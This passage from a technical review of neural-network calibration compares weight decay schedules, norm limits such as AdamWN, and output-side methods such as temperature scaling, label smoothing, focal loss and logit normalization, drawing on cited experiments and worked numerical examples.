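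The bounds are too loose to infer the confidence on one path from the confidence on the other. In a linear classifier, multiplying the norm by 3.415 raises a logit gap of 2.2 to 7.5 and a confidence of 0.9 to 0.9994. Wu and colleagues also analyze late training on separable data, where both paths approach the maximum-margin direction. If the support vectors, the examples that determine the maximum-margin separator, span the same space as the whole training set, the distance between the paths shrinks to zero when λ is chosen to suit each t. Otherwise, the distance can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues construct a data set of two examples where it does, though the growth they prove is only proportional to the log log of the norm.

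Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In these networks, early stopping fixes all the weights, whereas someone who stops relaxing the limit can keep training at the same weight size. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run, holding the output scale constant might have kept the late gains in accuracy without the rise in log loss.

### Scheduling the norm

Decoupled weight decay pulls the weights towards a norm of zero, which is not a norm that anyone wants them to reach. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, replaces zero with a target that can change during training. The resulting optimizer, AdamWN, repeats three steps:

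1. Make the usual Adam update, without weight decay.
2. Multiply the initial norm ‖θ₀‖ by the scheduled ratio r_t to get the current target.
3. Rescale the weights: θ ← θ − k(1 − r_t‖θ₀‖/‖θ‖)θ

The last step changes the norm to

(1 − k)‖θ‖ + k · r_t‖θ₀‖

This is a weighted average of the current norm and the target. With k = 1 the norm reaches the target in one step, and with r_t = 0 the rule is ordinary weight decay. Loshchilov used k = 0.01, which reduces the difference by 1 percent per step. For example, if the initial norm is 100 and the target ratio is 1.7, the target norm is 170. If the norm is 180 after the Adam update, the rescaling reduces it to 179.9.

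Loshchilov tested the method on the GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. An ordinary AdamW run with a decay of 0.1 and small batches ended with a weight norm 2.415 times its initial value. The AdamWN run raised its target linearly from 1.0 to 2.415 over the first 2,500 steps and held it there for the rest of the 50,000 steps. It reached slightly lower training and validation losses than the AdamW run.

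The difference was clearer in runs of 100,000 steps with batches about eight times as large. These runs used AdamW with three decay strengths and AdamWN with three final targets (2.0, 2.4 and 2.8). AdamWN progressed more slowly at first but later overtook AdamW. With a final target of 2.0, AdamWN ended at the same norm as AdamW with a decay of 0.1, but its validation loss was 2.884, compared with 2.902. The gap is small, but AdamW took 200,000 steps to reach 2.88.

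Loshchilov suggests that AdamW is inefficient because gradient steps enlarge the weights and decay then shrinks them. Most of GPT-2's weight matrices sit between normalization steps, so another possibility is that the schedule improved how fast they changed direction. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the final norm alone doesn't determine the loss.

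Like any norm limit, a target norm is also easier to plan than a decay strength, because the norm that a given decay strength produces depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

AdamWN would need changes before it could limit confidence. It raises the weight norm to the target when the norm is below it, even if this doesn't reduce the loss. Rescaling only when the norm is above the target would make the target an upper limit. The main experiments also did not constrain the normalization gains, and the last of these help set the logit scale. In a ten-layer ReLU network without normalization, increasing the weight norm by a factor of 2.415 in every layer would multiply the logits by more than 6,700. GPT-2 can withstand such growth only because normalization cancels most of its effect.

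### Lowering the decay

Most schedules change the decay strength, which changes the weight norm indirectly. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (2020), give a reason to lower the decay strength over time. In their image classifiers, the time needed to reach the best test accuracy was about c/λ, where λ is the decay strength and the constant c depends on the network, the data and the other settings. Networks with weaker decay took much longer to reach their best accuracy, but that accuracy was higher.

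For very wide networks whose outputs scale with the k-th power of the weights, they derive why the peak passes. The data's pull on the outputs fades by the factor

e^(−2(k−1)λt)

while the penalty keeps shrinking the outputs at the rate kλ. In a ten-layer network with λ = 0.01, the data's pull halves about every 4 units of training time. At λ = 0.001 that takes about 39 units. Eventually the penalty wins and the network starts to forget what it has learned.

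The AutoL2 schedule starts with an L2 penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1 and divides λ by 10 whenever the training loss (without the penalty) or the training error rises. A waiting period after each cut prevents several in quick succession. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 trained faster and reached higher accuracy with AutoL2 than with the best constant penalty. But when the learning rate also followed a schedule, a well-tuned constant penalty did better. This is a serious limitation because nearly all training runs lower the learning rate over time.

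The relation also predicts that the best constant penalty for a run of T epochs is about c/T. But for language models trained on repeated text, the best weight decay rose with the number of repetitions. Different measures may explain the conflict. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari measured the highest test accuracy at any point in a run, which growing overconfidence need not lower, while the language model studies used held-out log loss.

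Richemond and Guo (2019), in *Combining Learning Rate Decay and Weight Decay with Complexity Gradient Descent*, propose making λ proportional to the training loss:

λ_i = λ₀ · L(i)/L(0)

where L(i) is the smoothed loss at epoch i. They also propose a cosine that periodically restores the full penalty. They report no experiments, and their algorithms rescale the weights to a fixed norm after each step, which cancels nearly all of the penalty's effect. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, what remains is equivalent to a learning rate 0.2 percent higher.

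Without that rescaling, the rule would relax the penalty greatly. In the one-weight example with λ₀ = 0.1, the weight would settle at about 6.9 instead of 1.6, and the confidence at 0.999 instead of 0.84. This is risky with noisy labels, because memorizing them lowers the training loss, which would weaken the penalty just when it is needed. AutoL2 has a similar weakness because it doesn't use held-out data.

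A fixed schedule avoids such feedback. *SoMA* (Yun, Chae and colleagues, 2024) lowers the decay to zero along a cosine while fine-tuning large vision models. The aim is first to protect what the model learned in pretraining, then to let it fit the new task. The method trains only small added matrices, which start out as the weakest singular components of the original weights. Adding the cosine schedule raised the average segmentation score on unfamiliar kinds of images from 67.7 to 68.3 and the detection score from 53.8 to 54.3, though these scores measure accuracy, not confidence. In one of the layers examined, the schedule increased the relative change in the weakest quarter of the directions from 4.1 to 6.2, but in the strongest quarter only from 0.075 to 0.084. The relaxation therefore allowed more change mainly where the method was meant to change the model.

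Constrained Parameter Regularization can use the opposite order, with no limit at first and a fixed one later. Franke and colleagues found that a good default was to set the bounds after twice the length of the learning rate warm-up, which is 1,000 of 20,000 steps in their CIFAR-100 runs. They also tested cosine schedules for weight decay on the same task, and decreasing the decay beat keeping it constant but did not beat their own method. Tightening the bounds each time a matrix fell back below its limit brought no substantial gain. In their GPT-2 runs, the bounded models started more slowly than those trained with AdamW but finished better, as in Loshchilov's experiment.

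### Decay tied to the learning rate

A constant decay setting can unintentionally tighten or relax the limit on the weights when the learning rate changes. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay*, consider decay that shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction λ′ at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is like adding a penalty of strength λ′/η to the loss, so the penalty grows as the learning rate η falls, and the optimum of the penalized loss keeps moving. They prove that training may then never settle at a non-zero solution.

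| Fraction of the weights removed per step | Equivalent penalty after the learning rate falls tenfold |
|---|---|
| constant | 10 times as strong |
| proportional to η | unchanged |
| proportional to η² | a tenth as strong |

Most software libraries use the version in the middle row, which gave lower test error than the one in the top row when Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent. Their method, Stable Weight Decay, extends the idea to Adam and aims to keep the solution in place during training rather than let it move outwards. It couples decay to the effective learning rate, which rises when the gradients shrink, so the decay can get stronger late in training, whereas the schedules above get weaker. With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the method reduced test error from 22.99 percent with AdamW to 21.76 percent.

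The bottom row is the correction that Defazio and Chou proposed for AdamW. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes the same correction and stresses its relevance to Muon, which is replacing AdamW for training the largest models. For an output layer, the correction in effect relaxes the limit without considering held-out confidence.

### When decay matters

If weight decay helps mainly early in training, it can be relaxed early with little harm to performance. Golatkar and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers did about as well with decay in roughly the first quarter of training as with decay throughout. Starting decay only after the first quarter gave about the same results as using none. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment on three networks and data sets, switching decay off or on at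 epoch 50, and found the same pattern.

Most of the growth in the weight norm happened near the start of training. Early decay prevented this growth, and the norm stayed low after the decay ended. Late decay needed many epochs to shrink weights that had already grown. Almost all the layers had batch normalization, so when the weights were smaller, each step changed their direction more. To check that the norms explained the benefit of early decay, Bjorck and colleagues trained networks without any decay and rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the norms of the earlier runs. This roughly reproduced the accuracy of each schedule, so the benefit came mainly from the norms that early decay produced.

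In one experiment with shuffled labels, which left nothing general to learn, the weights moved a long way but their norm stayed almost constant. This is a reason not to relax the limit based on the norm alone.

Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, stopped weight decay at many different times. The gap between test loss and training loss shrank as decay lasted longer, but levelled off once decay lasted about 200 epochs. They argue that by then decay and the gradient had balanced and the weights no longer changed much. After switching decay off, they trained only until the training loss reached a set threshold. The weights therefore did not have long to grow back, so the result is little evidence of how confident a network would be after a long period without decay.

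Such a period could completely undo the effect on confidence. The one-weight example shows this when run for a training time of 4,000, with a penalty of λ = 0.01 during different parts of the run.

| When the penalty applies | Final weight | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.4 | 0.966 |
| First quarter only | 8.0 | 0.9997 |
| Last quarter only | 3.4 | 0.966 |
| Never | 8.3 | 0.9998 |

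An early penalty has almost no lasting effect, because the weight starts growing again as soon as the penalty ends, while a late penalty works as well as a permanent one. This is the reverse of the finding for accuracy. The example has no direction to learn and no normalization, so it describes only the scale of an output layer. In a real classifier, early decay on the inner layers may improve what the network learns, but the output layer still needs a limit on its weights at the end of training. Neither Bjorck and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report calibration, so their results don't show that decay can end early without making the network overconfident.

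### Tests on language models

Recent experiments support relaxing the decay in language model training too. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares five schedules on models with 162 million and 405 million parameters, trained on web text. The table gives the final loss.

| Schedule | 162M | 405M |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 3.3869 | 3.0537 |
| Best constant decay | 3.3779 | 3.0462 |
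| Decay of 0.3 for the first 10% of steps, then none | 3.3708 | 3.0287 |
| Decay falling linearly from 0.3 to zero over the first 20% | 3.3689 | 3.0257 |
| Decay falling linearly to zero over the whole run | 3.3668 | 3.0340 |

Every schedule that ended at zero beat the best constant decay. At 405 million parameters, the best constant decay lowered the loss by 0.0075 compared with none, and the best schedule lowered it by a further 0.0205, so timing mattered more than having decay at all. Decay does not have to end abruptly. The 20 percent slope did slightly better than the 10 percent window at both sizes, with the same total λ summed over all steps.

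The best schedule remains uncertain. The slope over the whole run ranked first on the smaller model and third on the larger one, but its starting decay also differed, at 0.1 on the smaller model and 0.04 on the larger. Some of the gaps between schedules are also small. On the smaller model, the 10 percent window beat constant decay by 0.0071 here and by 0.0058 in another group of runs.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that decay of the form

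λ(t) = ω/t

consistently beat constant decay for AdamW and for AdEMAMix, a relative of Adam with a longer memory of past gradients. With ω = 1 and a constant learning rate multiplier of 1, a weight without gradient updates would halve between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and halve again by step 4,000. The optimizer's memory of old updates thus lengthens in proportion to the time it has been running. Constant decay forgets at the same rate throughout.

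The same 1/t scaling appears in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, where λ = 1/(ηt) matches a penalty to each moment of gradient descent, and in the rule that the best constant penalty is about c/T. The three results concern different quantities, namely a penalized optimum, a constant setting for a whole run, and decay applied step by step. In all three, longer training goes with weaker regularization, but none of them shows that the resulting confidence will match accuracy.

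None of the schedule studies cited here reports how calibration changes along the schedule. The language model experiments compare only final losses. Fitting a temperature at each saved checkpoint under two schedules would test this with little compute.

### Using held-out data to set the pace

Until such tests exist, it is safer to use separate schedules for the inner layers and the output scale. Decay on normalized inner layers can follow one of the schedules that lowered the final loss. For the output layer, held-out data should determine how far the limit rises.

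The fitted temperature gives the size of the adjustment directly. In the capped-logit example, a cap of 1 gives a best temperature of 1/2.2, or 0.46. Dividing the cap by this temperature gives 2.2, the ideal value. At a cap of 4, the best temperature is 1.8, which shows that the cap has gone too far. For a network with normalization before its output layer, the procedure could be:

1. Hold the last normalization's gains and shifts fixed, and start with a tight limit on the norm of the output layer, including any biases.
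2. At each evaluation, fit a temperature on held-out data.
3. If the temperature is below 1 and the output layer is at its limit, divide the limit by the temperature. If single evaluations are noisy, go only part of the way.
4. If the temperature is 1 or higher, leave the limit where it is. If it stays above 1, lower the limit.
5. Finish relaxing before the learning rate gets close to zero, because the weights can no longer grow much after that.

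No published experiment has tested this exact procedure. It also uses the held-out set many times, so the final calibration measurement needs separate data.

Relaxing the limit is worthwhile only if it lowers the log loss at the fitted temperature as well as the raw log loss. If it lowers only the raw loss, rescaling the logits after training would give the same improvement.

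## When to restrain the outputs instead of the weights

A weight limit lowers confidence only by making the logits smaller, often by an amount that is hard to predict. Other methods act directly on the logits or the probabilities, either by correcting a trained network or by changing the loss during training. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) gives the main argument for acting on outputs directly, which is that probabilities have a natural scale, whereas the importance of one weight depends on the values of the others.

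### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling applies the temperature T fitted on held-out data to the finished network:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Temperature scaling has the same effect as dividing the output layer's weights and biases by the temperature T, so it amounts to shrinking the output layer once, after training.

Guo and colleagues found that this simple correction was usually enough. It cut the ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 percent for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48 to 1.86 percent for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It helped less on 20 Newsgroups, where the ECE fell from 8.02 to 4.11 percent.

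More flexible corrections did not do better overall. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Matrix scaling mixes the logits of different classes, which on CIFAR-100 means fitting 10,100 numbers to 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted, and the 110-layer network's ECE rose to 25.49 percent. Scaling all the logits by a single number worked well, which suggests that they were mainly too large overall, as one would expect if the weights had grown too much.

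Temperature scaling never changes a predicted class. Suppose overfitting raises a two-class network's held-out error from 12 to 18 percent, and the network is equally confident in all its predictions. The best temperature brings its confidence to 0.82 and its log loss to 0.471. Before it overfitted, the network could have reached 0.367. Temperature scaling can't remove this difference, which comes from the extra mistakes.

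### Confidence penalty and label smoothing

The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the entropy H from the log loss:

loss = −log p_y − β·H(p), with H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Here y is the correct class and β is the strength of the penalty. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Unlike plain log loss, this loss has a finite minimum. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by the same gap q, the minimum on a training example is where

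q · p_y = 1/β

With two classes and β = 0.5, the gap stops growing at 2.2 and the confidence at 0.90. With β = 1, they stop at 1.3 and 0.78. With ten classes and β = 1, the confidence stops at only 0.48, so a β that works for one task can be much too high for another.

Label smoothing changes the training target instead. In the version that Mukhoti and colleagues use, the correct class gets a target of 1 − α, and the other K − 1 classes share α equally:

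loss = −(1 − α) log p_y − (α/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} log p_k

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so confidence on the training data stops at 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and ten classes, this is 0.95, which requires a gap of 5.1 between the correct class's logit and each of the others. Label smoothing also pushes all the wrong classes towards the same probability, whereas the confidence penalty doesn't specify how the network should divide probability among them. A picture of a BMW can therefore still get a higher probability for "Audi" than for "carrot" under the confidence penalty.

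Pereyra and colleagues added each method to networks that already used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

| Task and measure | Dropout only | With label smoothing | With confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 without augmentation, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank (news text), perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| TIMIT (speech), phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

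The confidence penalty didn't help on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, and neither method made much difference to a translation model that used dropout. On MNIST, the confidence penalty gave 1.17 percent error. An earlier network with dropout and a max-norm limit on its weights had reached 0.95 percent, but its layers were eight times as wide. These comparisons measure prediction quality, not calibration.

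### Focal loss and squentropy

The formula for focal loss, which plays down confidently classified examples, is

loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ · log p_y

It sets no ceiling, because the loss still reaches its minimum only at p_y = 1. It does slow the approach. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the last layer's gradient on an example is the log loss gradient multiplied by

g = (1 − p_y)^γ − γ · p_y · (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) · log p_y

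For γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at a probability of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. In the one-weight example, confidence reaches about 0.95 by t = 10,000 under focal loss, compared with 0.9999 under log loss. From then on, the weight grows like (log t)/4 under focal loss instead of log t. Because the factor is above 1 at low probabilities and below 1 at high ones, the last layer's weights in the paper's CIFAR-10 runs were larger than under log loss early in training but smaller later. If γ is 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes at a probability of about 0.5, and training fails.

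The next table gives ECEs in percent before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets. Focal loss used γ = 3 and label smoothing α = 0.05. Mukhoti and colleagues chose each temperature for the lowest held-out ECE, not the lowest log loss.

| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35 → 1.35 (2.5) | 2.96 → 1.67 (0.9) | 1.48 → 1.42 (1.1) |
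| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 → 3.42 (2.1) | 7.81 → 4.01 (1.1) | 5.13 → 1.97 (1.1) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.32 → 5.48 (1.4) | 15.23 → 6.51 (0.7) | 1.87 → 1.87 (1.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 → 2.39 (3.4) | 4.79 → 2.54 (1.1) | 8.67 → 3.51 (1.5) |
| Film reviews | 7.37 → 2.62 (1.8) | 4.84 → 4.11 (1.2) | 16.05 → 1.78 (0.5) |

The image results are for a 50-layer ResNet. Focal loss gave good calibration on images without correction, but it made the network badly underconfident on film reviews, as the temperature of 0.5 shows. Label smoothing had the same effect on Tiny ImageNet. Focal loss changed the error rate by less than one percentage point on four of the datasets and raised it from 26.68 to 29.26 percent on 20 Newsgroups.

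After temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than log loss on three of the five datasets. Wang and colleagues, who argue that methods like focal loss make networks harder to correct after training, found that log loss had the lower ECE on CIFAR-100. It is still unclear whether focal loss has this effect.

Squentropy adds a squared term to the log loss, as Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, propose:

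loss = −log p_y + (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} z_k²

The squared term pulls the wrong classes' logits towards zero. The correct logit can still grow without limit, but widening the gap by driving the other logits further below zero now increases the squared term. The term has no strength setting to tune. Hui and colleagues compared squentropy with log loss and a squared-error loss, mostly reusing settings optimized for log loss. Squentropy had the lowest ECE in 26 of 32 tasks.

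For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, squentropy lowered the ECE from 17.9 to 10.9 percent compared with log loss and raised accuracy from 76.7 to 77.5 percent. An ECE of 10.9 percent still needs correction. An EfficientNet on ImageNet had a higher ECE and lower accuracy with squentropy than with log loss. Squentropy also kept the norm of the last layer much smaller than log loss did throughout training in the three image classifiers whose weights were tracked. So a loss on the outputs can restrain the weights too, though none of these experiments tests whether the smaller weights caused the better calibration.

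### The ceiling under logit normalization

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, remove the length of the logit vector z from the training loss. They divide the vector by its length ‖z‖ and by a fixed parameter τ:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k/(τ‖z‖)) ]

The logits in the loss therefore always have length 1/τ, which puts a ceiling on confidence. Two entries of a vector of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so no logit gap can exceed 2/τ. From this, Wei and colleagues derive

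loss ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) · e^(−2/τ))

With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can't fall below 0.797, so the confidence in a correct prediction can't exceed e^−0.797 ≈ 0.45.

The true ceiling is lower still, because a vector with entries of 1 and −1 is already longer than 1. The best vector of length 1 has 0.949 for the correct class and −0.105 for each of the other nine. The gap is then √(10/9), or 1.054, which gives a loss of 1.42 and a confidence of 0.24. In general,

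highest confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−√(K/(K − 1))/τ))

| τ (ten classes) | Ceiling from the simple bound | Exact ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

A τ of 0.24 would cap confidence at 0.90 with ten classes, but at 0.40 with a hundred. Wei and colleagues did not use τ this way. Their default for CIFAR-10 was 0.04, because a high minimum loss can make training difficult.

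A network trained with logit normalization applies softmax to its original logits at test time, but the training loss doesn't determine their scale. On CIFAR-10, the network's logits had an average length of only 1.48. A logit vector of that length can't give a confidence above 0.35, although the network was right about 95 percent of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 66.95 percent. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.41 percent, compared with 0.66 percent for a network trained on log loss. Logit normalization therefore needs a fitted temperature before anyone uses the probabilities.

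Logit normalization is mainly useful for recognizing inputs unlike the training data. Wei and colleagues compared it with a simple penalty on the length of the logit vector. They set a confidence threshold that accepts 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, then counted how many images from six other collections also passed.

| Loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, house numbers | Foreign images accepted |
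|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Log loss with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| Logit normalization | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty shrank the logits on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which did not help to tell them apart. A weight limit that only made all logits smaller would have the same weakness. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two ways in which logit normalization makes the features before the last layer collapse, and proposes a modified loss to prevent this.

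Logit normalization also changes what weight decay does. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only rescales the logit vector, and the loss divides out the vector's length. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so weight decay no longer limits the confidence computed in the loss, though it still affects how fast the network learns.

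### A direct comparison with a weight penalty

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares several output methods with an extra L2 penalty on the final layer, using 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet. It reports two sets of results, apparently from before and after temperature scaling.

| Method | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.947 → 0.941 | 0.016 → 0.044 |
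| Extra final-layer penalty | 0.976 → 0.908 | 0.081 → 0.038 |
| Logit penalty | 1.041 → 0.995 | 0.090 → 0.055 |
| Logit normalization | 0.965 → 0.949 | 0.069 → 0.049 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.912 → 0.895 | 0.066 → 0.043 |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the features and the class's weights. In the first set of results, the weight penalty had a higher log loss and a much higher ECE than label smoothing, but in the second set it was better on both. If the sets differ by a fitted temperature, most of the weight penalty's disadvantage came from a wrong logit scale, which is easy to correct. Label smoothing would then be preferable only if nobody planned to fit a temperature.

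### What a training temperature changes

Training with a temperature above 1 does not necessarily produce a less confident network, because the weights can grow to compensate. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, making every weight 58 percent larger cancels a temperature of 100. Truong's grokking experiments prevented this by holding the weight norm fixed.

Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at many temperatures. Most of the networks ended up about equally certain on the training data, but their test accuracy differed considerably, so final confidence can't explain temperature's effect on accuracy. The best average accuracy came at a temperature of about 100 without batch normalization and about 0.1 with it.

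They attribute the effect to when the network's features start to change. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. At a high temperature, the weights have to move further to change the probabilities, so the features start to change before the network has learned much. At a low temperature, the network can fit much of the data with its initial features. The best learning rate rose in proportion to the temperature, so the two need tuning together. Very high temperatures also made some runs fail.

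On ImageNet, a temperature of about 3.3 raised a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy from 76.51 to 77.37 percent, slightly above the 77.17 percent reached with label smoothing.

High training temperatures can also harm the features. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Unpacking Softmax* that high temperatures make the logits grow quickly, mostly along a few directions that reinforce each other from layer to layer. In a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the logits spanned 947 independent directions in the ordinary network but only 128 in the high-temperature one.

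Masarczyk and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each layer's outputs to test how well the features worked on a different dataset. The last layer did 5 percent worse than the best layer in the ordinary network and 22 percent worse in the high-temperature network. But high-temperature training also helped a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 reject CIFAR-10 images, reducing the share it wrongly accepted from 90 to 80 percent.

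The temperature can also change during training. *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) raises it, with the features and class weights fixed at length 1. The logits are multiplied by 16 at first and later by 4. If the cosines for two classes differ by 0.5, the scaled gap falls from 8 to 2, and the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.881. Relaxing a weight limit has the opposite effect, because it lets confidence rise. If relaxing the limit doubled a network's logits while the temperature also doubled, its probabilities would not change.

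The two schedules have different aims. Lowering confidence late in training keeps correctly classified examples producing gradients, which pull the features of each class closer together. In a test of finding pictures of the same car model, heating up raised the share of searches whose top match was correct from 71.1 to 74.7 percent. The test used car models absent from training, so it doesn't measure calibration. Pereyra and colleagues likewise suggest a confidence penalty that is weak early in training, to allow fast learning, and strong near the end, to prevent overfitting.

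### Choosing a method

Fitting a temperature first makes sense because it takes only a fraction of a second. If the loss is still too high at the best temperature, the network needs better training, for example with a weight limit. Combining restraints requires care because label smoothing and strong weight decay both lower confidence, and together they can make the network underconfident.

| Problem | Use | What to do |
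|---|---|---|
| The finished network is overconfident, but its error rate is acceptable | Output method | Fit a temperature |
| The error rate and the loss at the fitted temperature both rise during training | Weight limit | Tune the decay together with the learning rate and number of epochs |
| The network overfits, and people will rely on its probabilities | Both | Choose the decay by the loss at the fitted temperature, then apply that temperature |
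| There is too little held-out data to fit a temperature reliably | Either | Use moderate decay or label smoothing, with a strength that worked on a similar task |
| The network must recognize unfamiliar inputs | Output method | Try logit normalization, test it on such inputs, and fit a temperature |
| Normalized inner layers keep growing and learning slows down | Weight limit | Use decay or a fixed norm on those layers |
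| The features will be reused for other tasks | Weight limit, if any | Avoid high training temperatures and logit normalization unless they do well on those tasks |
| The network is underconfident | Neither | Relax the existing restraint, or fit a temperature below 1 |
| The fitted temperature is near 1 and held-out loss is still falling | Neither | Keep training |
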